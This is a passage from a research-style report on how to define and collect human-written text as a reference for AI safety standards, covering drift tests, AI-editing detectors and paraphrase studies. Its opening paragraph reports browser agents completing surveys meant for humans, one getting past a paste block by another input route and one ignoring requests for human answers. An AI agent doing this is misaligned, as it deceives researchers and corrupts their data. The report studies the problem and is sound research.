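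AI agents that operate a web browser can now complete a survey without any human answers. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three of them to fill in surveys. Google's Gemini refused every time. Claude completed many surveys, bypassing the block on pasting by entering text another way, but it refused all 30 times when the survey included a request for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of the 30 surveys with that request. A plain request is therefore worth including, though participants could choose an agent that is more likely to ignore it.

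### Supervised writing and speech

Keystroke records are easy to collect and reveal pasted text, but they don't reveal text that someone retypes from another screen. Xu and Malkin think retyping is unlikely in a short survey because it saves no time. But for a long essay, retyping may be much faster than composing. Xu and Malkin suggest recording participants' screens or using the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams, but they did not test either method, and a second device would get around both.

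Writing done in a supervised room without devices is much harder to fake. Contractor and Reyes had students write essays without aids under such conditions. But people behave differently when someone is watching. In a pilot with 88 student volunteers, Xu and Malkin did not see some common habits of online participants, such as visiting other websites during the survey. Supervised writing is reliably human, but it may be a poor guide to what people do in private. Few people will reveal harmful behaviour to a supervisor.

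Speech is available in larger amounts. At an assumed average of 6,000 words, the 824,634 podcast episodes that Yakura and colleagues kept contain about 5 billion words. But some speakers read from AI-written scripts, and podcasts include little of what people say in private. Neither supervision nor the use of speech can exclude habits that people have already picked up from chatbots.

### How much text each use needs

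Veselovsky and colleagues paid $1 for about 100 words, which gives a rough idea of what collecting new text costs. The table uses a ratio of 75 words per 100 tokens and excludes supervision costs.

| Purpose | Amount of text | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Small test sample | 1,000 answers of 100 words | $1,000 |
| Fine-tuning on a large scale | 1 billion tokens | $7.5 million |
| A corpus the size of talkie's | 260 billion tokens | about $2 billion |
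| A corpus the size of MAI-Base-1's | 30 trillion tokens | about $225 billion |

At four minutes per 100 words, 7.5 million people would have to write full-time for a year to produce the largest corpus. All the podcast episodes would supply about 0.02% of it. A full-size base model therefore has to learn mainly from existing text.

A fixed sample of old human answers could instead serve as a drift test, which shows whether successive models are moving away from people:

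1. A developer finds tasks that people answered before 2022, and keeps the answers private so that no model can train on them.
2. Each new base model answers the same tasks many times.
3. The developer compares how often particular habits appear in the old human answers and in the model's.
4. A new group of people answers the same tasks under supervision.

The last step helps to separate changes in the model from changes in people, which can otherwise hide each other. If the model and the new group differ from the old answers in the same way, people have changed too, though the test cannot show whether AI caused that change.

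A small sample is enough for common habits. If people use the evasive phrase from the first section in 1% of answers, 1,000 human answers will contain it about 10 times and rarely more than 17 times. A base model trained on a corpus with 24% AI text would use it about 80 times. The developer could also adjust the model until it uses the phrase in 1% of answers, as people do. This corrects only the habits that someone has thought to measure.

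Measuring rare behaviour takes far more text. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 human answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With q = 0.01, a developer could then promise only that a quantilizer would show the behaviour at most 3% of the time. To establish a human rate below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million answers, none showing the behaviour. Those answers would cost $3 million at the same rate of pay, and would cover only the situations that the tasks describe.

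## What counts as human text when people write with AI?

No single definition of human text works for every case in which people write with AI. A developer who wants a safety standard needs to know how far a person's decisions shaped a text and how far the AI systems under test did. Both now shape many texts. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to work on text the user supplied rather than write something new.

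### Five definitions and five cases

Someone might call a text human because:

- a person typed it
- a person originated its content
- a person endorses it
- the person would have written it without AI
- it comes from a named population at a named date

A plumber who answers questions on a home repair forum might correct her spelling with software, write in Polish and post a machine translation, or have an assistant improve the wording of her draft. She might also ask an assistant for an answer and correct it. Or she might write without help, in a style she learned from reading AI answers. The table shows whether each answer would count as human text.

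| Definition | Spelling corrected | Machine translation | Own draft, polished by AI | AI draft, corrected by her | Unassisted, style learned from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She typed it | Nearly all of it | No | Only the words that survive | Only her corrections | Yes |
| She originated the content | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Depends on her prompt | Unclear |
| She endorses it | Yes | Only if she can read it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
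| She would have written it without AI | Yes | No, but she wrote the original | Not in these words | Unknown | Unknown |
| It comes from plumbers in 2021 | Yes | Yes | Hardly arises | Hardly arises | Hardly arises |
| It comes from plumbers in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Typing and content

Typing is the easiest of these to check, because software can record keystrokes, but it is a poor basis for a safety standard. By this test, an assistant's answer counts as entirely human if the plumber retypes it from another screen, while an answer she dictates to transcription software doesn't count as human at all, even though she made every decision in it.

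Judging by content works better for dictation and translation, because the text is attributed to whoever decided what to say. This suits a standard about decisions, such as how often plumbers tell people to leave a gas boiler alone. It suits a standard about flattery or evasiveness much less well, because an assistant can add both without changing the plumber's advice. Editing does change wording. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times.

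We can't always divide a text into the person's part and the assistant's. Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, we can attribute each word to one or the other. If a model paraphrases the person's paragraph, every sentence combines the person's ideas with the model's wording, so labelling single words as human or AI no longer makes sense.

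Whether the corrected AI draft counts as human text depends on what the plumber gave the assistant, which a reader can't see. The finished answer could be identical whether she gave it her full diagnosis to write up or just pasted in the customer's question.

### Endorsement

A person who signs a text takes responsibility for it, which is often what an employer or a journal cares about. But people readily approve text they would not have written. In an experiment described in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors editing scientific abstracts changed AI-generated ones less than human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average. When they didn't know the source, they thought the AI versions were closer to ready for submission.

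What people approve also depends on the drafts they are given. Suppose they start from the drafts of an assistant that uses the evasive phrase from the first section in 30% of answers, while people use it in 1%. If they remove the phrase half of the time, they would still publish it in 15% of answers, all of which they had read and approved. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue more generally that human validation is part of the loop, because people choose among wordings that a model proposed, and by standards that earlier AI text may have influenced.

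Endorsement therefore shows what people accept, which is useful evidence about their preferences. But setting a limit based on how rarely people do something requires evidence about their behaviour.

### What the person would have written

The question of what someone would have written without AI comes closest to the purpose of a human reference, and in some cases a saved text provides a good answer. The plumber wrote her Polish original before the translation. Her rough draft is close to what she would have posted without the assistant, although she might have revised it further herself. A developer who could collect such originals and drafts would not need to reconstruct what people would have written.

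The corrected AI draft has no earlier human version. Without the model, the person who corrected it might have written a shorter answer or not replied at all. Many web pages would probably not exist if a model hadn't made them easy to produce.

The unassisted answer is even harder. The plumber wrote it without AI in the sense that no assistant was open at the time. Removing the influence of everything she had read would mean imagining the last few years of her life, and the lives of the people she learned from, without AI. Even for whole populations, researchers have so far estimated this only for single words.

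Liapis and Panagopoulos describe a related problem they call provenance laundering. Once a writer has made an AI's wording her own, readers trust it as they trust her, and even she may not know where it came from. Labelling AI-written documents doesn't prevent this, because the wording stays in use outside the labelled document.

### A named population at a named date

Naming a population and a date is a way to describe a whole collection of texts without judging each one separately. It also makes the reference more precise than "human" does, since that word covers Victorian newspaper editors, paid survey workers and a student volunteer who steers a simulated robot, and nobody should expect the same behaviour from all of them.

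Defining human text by date also works for people who may have learned to write partly from AI text, where the other definitions fail. If the reference is what plumbers wrote in 2021, nobody has to investigate how a particular plumber learned to write, because few people had read much AI text by then. The drawback is that such an archive goes out of date.

If the collection is dated 2026, all five of the plumber's answers count, because that is how plumbers write now. The collection is then accurate but not independent of AI, so a developer who uses it to check an assistant also has to know how much AI has influenced it.

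### Measuring the degree of AI editing

Thai and colleagues built EditLens, a detector that scores how much AI has edited a text. They took texts from before the release of large language models in 2022 and had current models edit them with 303 different instructions, from fixing grammar to rewriting everything. They then measured the distance between the embeddings of each original and its edited version. A distance of 0.03 or less became a score of 0, and 0.15 or more became a score of 1. Between these limits the score rises linearly, so a distance of 0.09 gives 0.5.

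Thai and colleagues chose the lower limit by looking at examples and deciding which edits were so small that "the authorship is still entirely human". They set the upper limit where it best separated the most heavily edited texts from texts a model had written from scratch.

Researchers who use the detector set their own cut-offs. Pew Research Center used 0.2 for Open Pangram, a version of EditLens. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and everything between as edited. A page that scores 0.18 therefore counts as human under Pew's cut-off but as AI-edited under the paper's.

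The scores rise with the amount of editing. When Thai and colleagues applied five AI edits in a row to human texts, the average score rose with each edit. In the 1,768 edits they collected from the writing tool Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" the highest.

But EditLens scores only the finished text, so identical texts get the same score however they were written. Suppose ten people post the same short answer. Seven wrote it themselves, so their true score is 0. The other three had an assistant rewrite a draft so heavily that their true score is 0.8. The best possible detector would give all ten the average, 0.24, which is wrong for every one of them, and both sets of cut-offs would class all ten as AI-edited.

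### Rewriting the same text again and again

Philosophers have long asked whether Theseus's ship was still the same ship after the Athenians replaced its planks one by one. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about text. They collected writing by people and six language models, had four programs paraphrase it three times in a row, and trained classifiers to recognise the seven original sources.

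The best classifier scored 0.77 out of 1 on unaltered text. It scored 0.33 after ChatGPT paraphrased the text once, 0.31 after a second paraphrase and 0.29 after a third. A program that rewrites one sentence at a time lowered the score less, to 0.55 after the first round. When the researchers instead counted ChatGPT as the author of the text it had paraphrased, its first paraphrase lowered the score by only about 7%. ChatGPT changed the style far more than the content, and made the style more like its own.

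So AI editing comes in degrees, but one ordinary request to paraphrase can take a text most of the way from human-written to AI-written. Repeated rewriting also has no natural end point. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase sentences over 500 successive rounds, sampling each word according to its probability. In the last 50 rounds, between 66% and 76% of these chains of rewrites, depending on the source of the sentences, were still producing sentences that had not appeared before.

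Tripto and colleagues conclude that authorship depends on the task. They would credit the original writer where ideas matter most, as in a scientific article, but count a substantial paraphrase as the paraphraser's work where style matters most, as in AI detection. In their own detection tests, however, the choice that worked better varied with the type of text. A trained detector did better on news articles when the original writer still counted as the author after paraphrasing (0.83 against 0.60), but better on forum answers when the paraphraser did (0.88 against 0.51). They note that paraphrasing changes informal writing more.

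A safety standard can't choose between ideas and style, because an assistant's faults may lie in either.

### Does a gradual boundary make the category useless?

Human text, like many useful categories, has a gradual boundary, but the two ends of the scale are clear. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that scores each word for AI editing, and tests it on 86 sets of texts, each with a human draft, a human revision and an AI-edited version. The drafts and the human revisions both averaged 0.011. The AI-edited versions averaged 0.594, and in every set the AI-edited version scored higher than both human ones. This detector, at least, can therefore distinguish ordinary human revision from AI editing.

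It is less clear how to classify text that AI drafts and a person then edits. When experts edited AI answers, the EditLens score fell in 89% of cases, and the score from the main version of MixDetect fell in 67%. The two tests used different selections from the same collection. When professional writers edited AI paragraphs, the MixDetect score fell in 97% of cases. It also fell, by a smaller amount, in passages the writers had left alone, presumably because the detector reads each word in context. A lower score means the text has become less like AI text, but a person starting from scratch might still not have written it.

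The boundary between human and AI text is gradual, so many small edits can also cross it unnoticed, just as a model can drift when developers replace its reference after every round of training. Comparing each version with the original draft reveals the accumulated change.

Developers could also do without a boundary and estimate how far the reference would move if the assistant changed. Suppose that a corpus consists of 60% untouched text, 30% text that an assistant polished and 10% text that it wrote. The assistant then becomes evasive 10 percentage points more often. If the polished texts follow by 2 points and the AI-written ones by 9, the corpus as a whole moves by

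0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5 points

A sharp definition would put the AI share at 10% if it counted the polished texts as human, or 40% if it counted them as AI. The 1.5 points describe the problem for a safety standard more directly, and using them doesn't require anyone to decide whether a polished text is human.

This influence would differ between behaviours, and a single editing score can't show that. Bao and colleagues split their score into the share of words affected and the average size of the change. An overall score of 0.08 could mean slight changes to 80% of the words or a near-total rewrite of 10% of them. The rewrite matters much more if that 10% is the paragraph in which the plumber decides whether to give dangerous advice.

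Deletions are a particular weakness of these methods. One of the two distance measures that Thai and colleagues tried ignores them, and Bao and colleagues give them no label, because a deleted word has no place in the finished text. If an assistant shortened an answer by cutting "turn off the gas first", it could make the answer unsafe, and such a measure would show almost no change.

### Have tools always shaped writing?

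There is a good case that human text was not pure before AI. Print, dictionaries, schools and search engines all changed how people write, and spelling checkers and machine translation were common long before ChatGPT, so a corpus from 2021 already contains their effects. Excluding AI-assisted text would also affect some groups of writers more than others. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study of consumer complaints to a US federal agency, in which AI use was modestly higher in areas with less education. They suggest that AI can help people write in official language they would otherwise struggle with. A reference without assisted text would lose some of these people's current writing and give more weight to those who write confidently alone.

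Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that earlier tools shaped language too, but say language models differ because they combine several features. They produce new wording rather than just retrieving it, and offer it in many fields at once, while the writer is still working out what to say. A few models serve very large populations, and their users can't see the choices that shaped the suggestions. A dictionary has some of this central influence, but readers know who compiled it and can look up what it recommends.

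A simpler difference, for a safety standard, is that an AI assistant influences the text it is tested against. Dictionaries also influence web text, but nobody uses that text to find out whether a dictionary deceives people. Some older tools did raise this problem on a small scale. For example, anyone who judged a translation program against translations from the web risked comparing it with its own work. The objection to AI text is therefore about what the reference is used for, and it holds even if people have always written with tools.

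It also applies to light polishing that leaves the meaning alone. Geng and colleagues point out a standard mathematical result about rewriting. If two collections of text go through the same random process, the KL divergence between them cannot grow. Suppose people and site owners run everything they publish through one polishing tool, whoever wrote the draft. The tool keeps the evasive phrase in 60% of the answers that contain it and adds it to 10% of those that don't (invented figures).

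| Times polished | Phrase in human drafts | Phrase in AI drafts | Divergence of AI from human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 0.78 nats |
| 1 | 10.5% | 25% | 0.08 nats |
| 2 | 15.3% | 22.5% | 0.02 nats |

After one round of polishing, about nine-tenths of the measured difference between the two collections is gone, even though the people and the assistant would still write the same drafts. Later analysis of the polished texts alone cannot recover what the polishing removed, because analysis is just another process applied to both collections.

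Complete separation between people and AI systems is impossible, and a standard doesn't require it. Assistants learned from human text, and imitation is meant to make them resemble the people they learned from. The problem arises only when AI systems influence how people write. The finished texts look the same whichever way the influence ran, so a developer has to know when and how people wrote them.

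### Is independence enough without human origin?

The standard needs text from people, not just text that is independent of today's assistants, because harmful actions must be rare in the reference. A program that picks computer commands at random is independent too, but it would make a terrible reference. Suppose it chooses among 1,000 commands, one of which deletes a customer's files. It would run that command once in 1,000 cases, whereas a person might do so once in a million. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on the program could delete the files in up to one in 10 cases, while one based on people could do so in at most one in 10,000.

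We can expect harmful actions to be rare in human text because it comes from people. People mostly avoid such actions because they understand the consequences, fear punishment or care about others. A random program has no such reasons, so its independence does not guarantee safety at all.

Another AI system would be a more serious candidate for the reference. It might behave better than people, who sometimes commit fraud and insult one another. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, model-written documents about well-behaved AI made a base model choose misaligned actions far less often. A developer could build a whole reference from carefully chosen AI text, but someone would have to establish that the text was good, even in rare cases that nobody thought to check. A human reference was attractive because it covered such cases without anyone listing them. The other AI system may also share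 the faults of the one being compared with it, since models from different companies often give similar answers.

Human text also fails as a reference if it isn't independent of AI. If people have learned an assistant's evasive habits, their writing can't be used to show that the assistant is evasive. A standard for AI behaviour therefore needs text that is both human and independent of AI, though each can be a matter of degree.

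With this approach, a developer can keep the plumber's answer with corrected spelling, since spelling software hardly affects any behaviour of interest. For the translated and polished answers, the Polish original and the rough draft are better evidence than the published versions. The unassisted answer belongs in a collection with a date on it, which the developer can compare with older ones.

When a plumber corrects an AI draft, her corrections record what someone who knows the job does when an assistant gets it wrong. No archive from before 2022 contains that. The corrected draft itself shouldn't count as an example of how plumbers answer questions.
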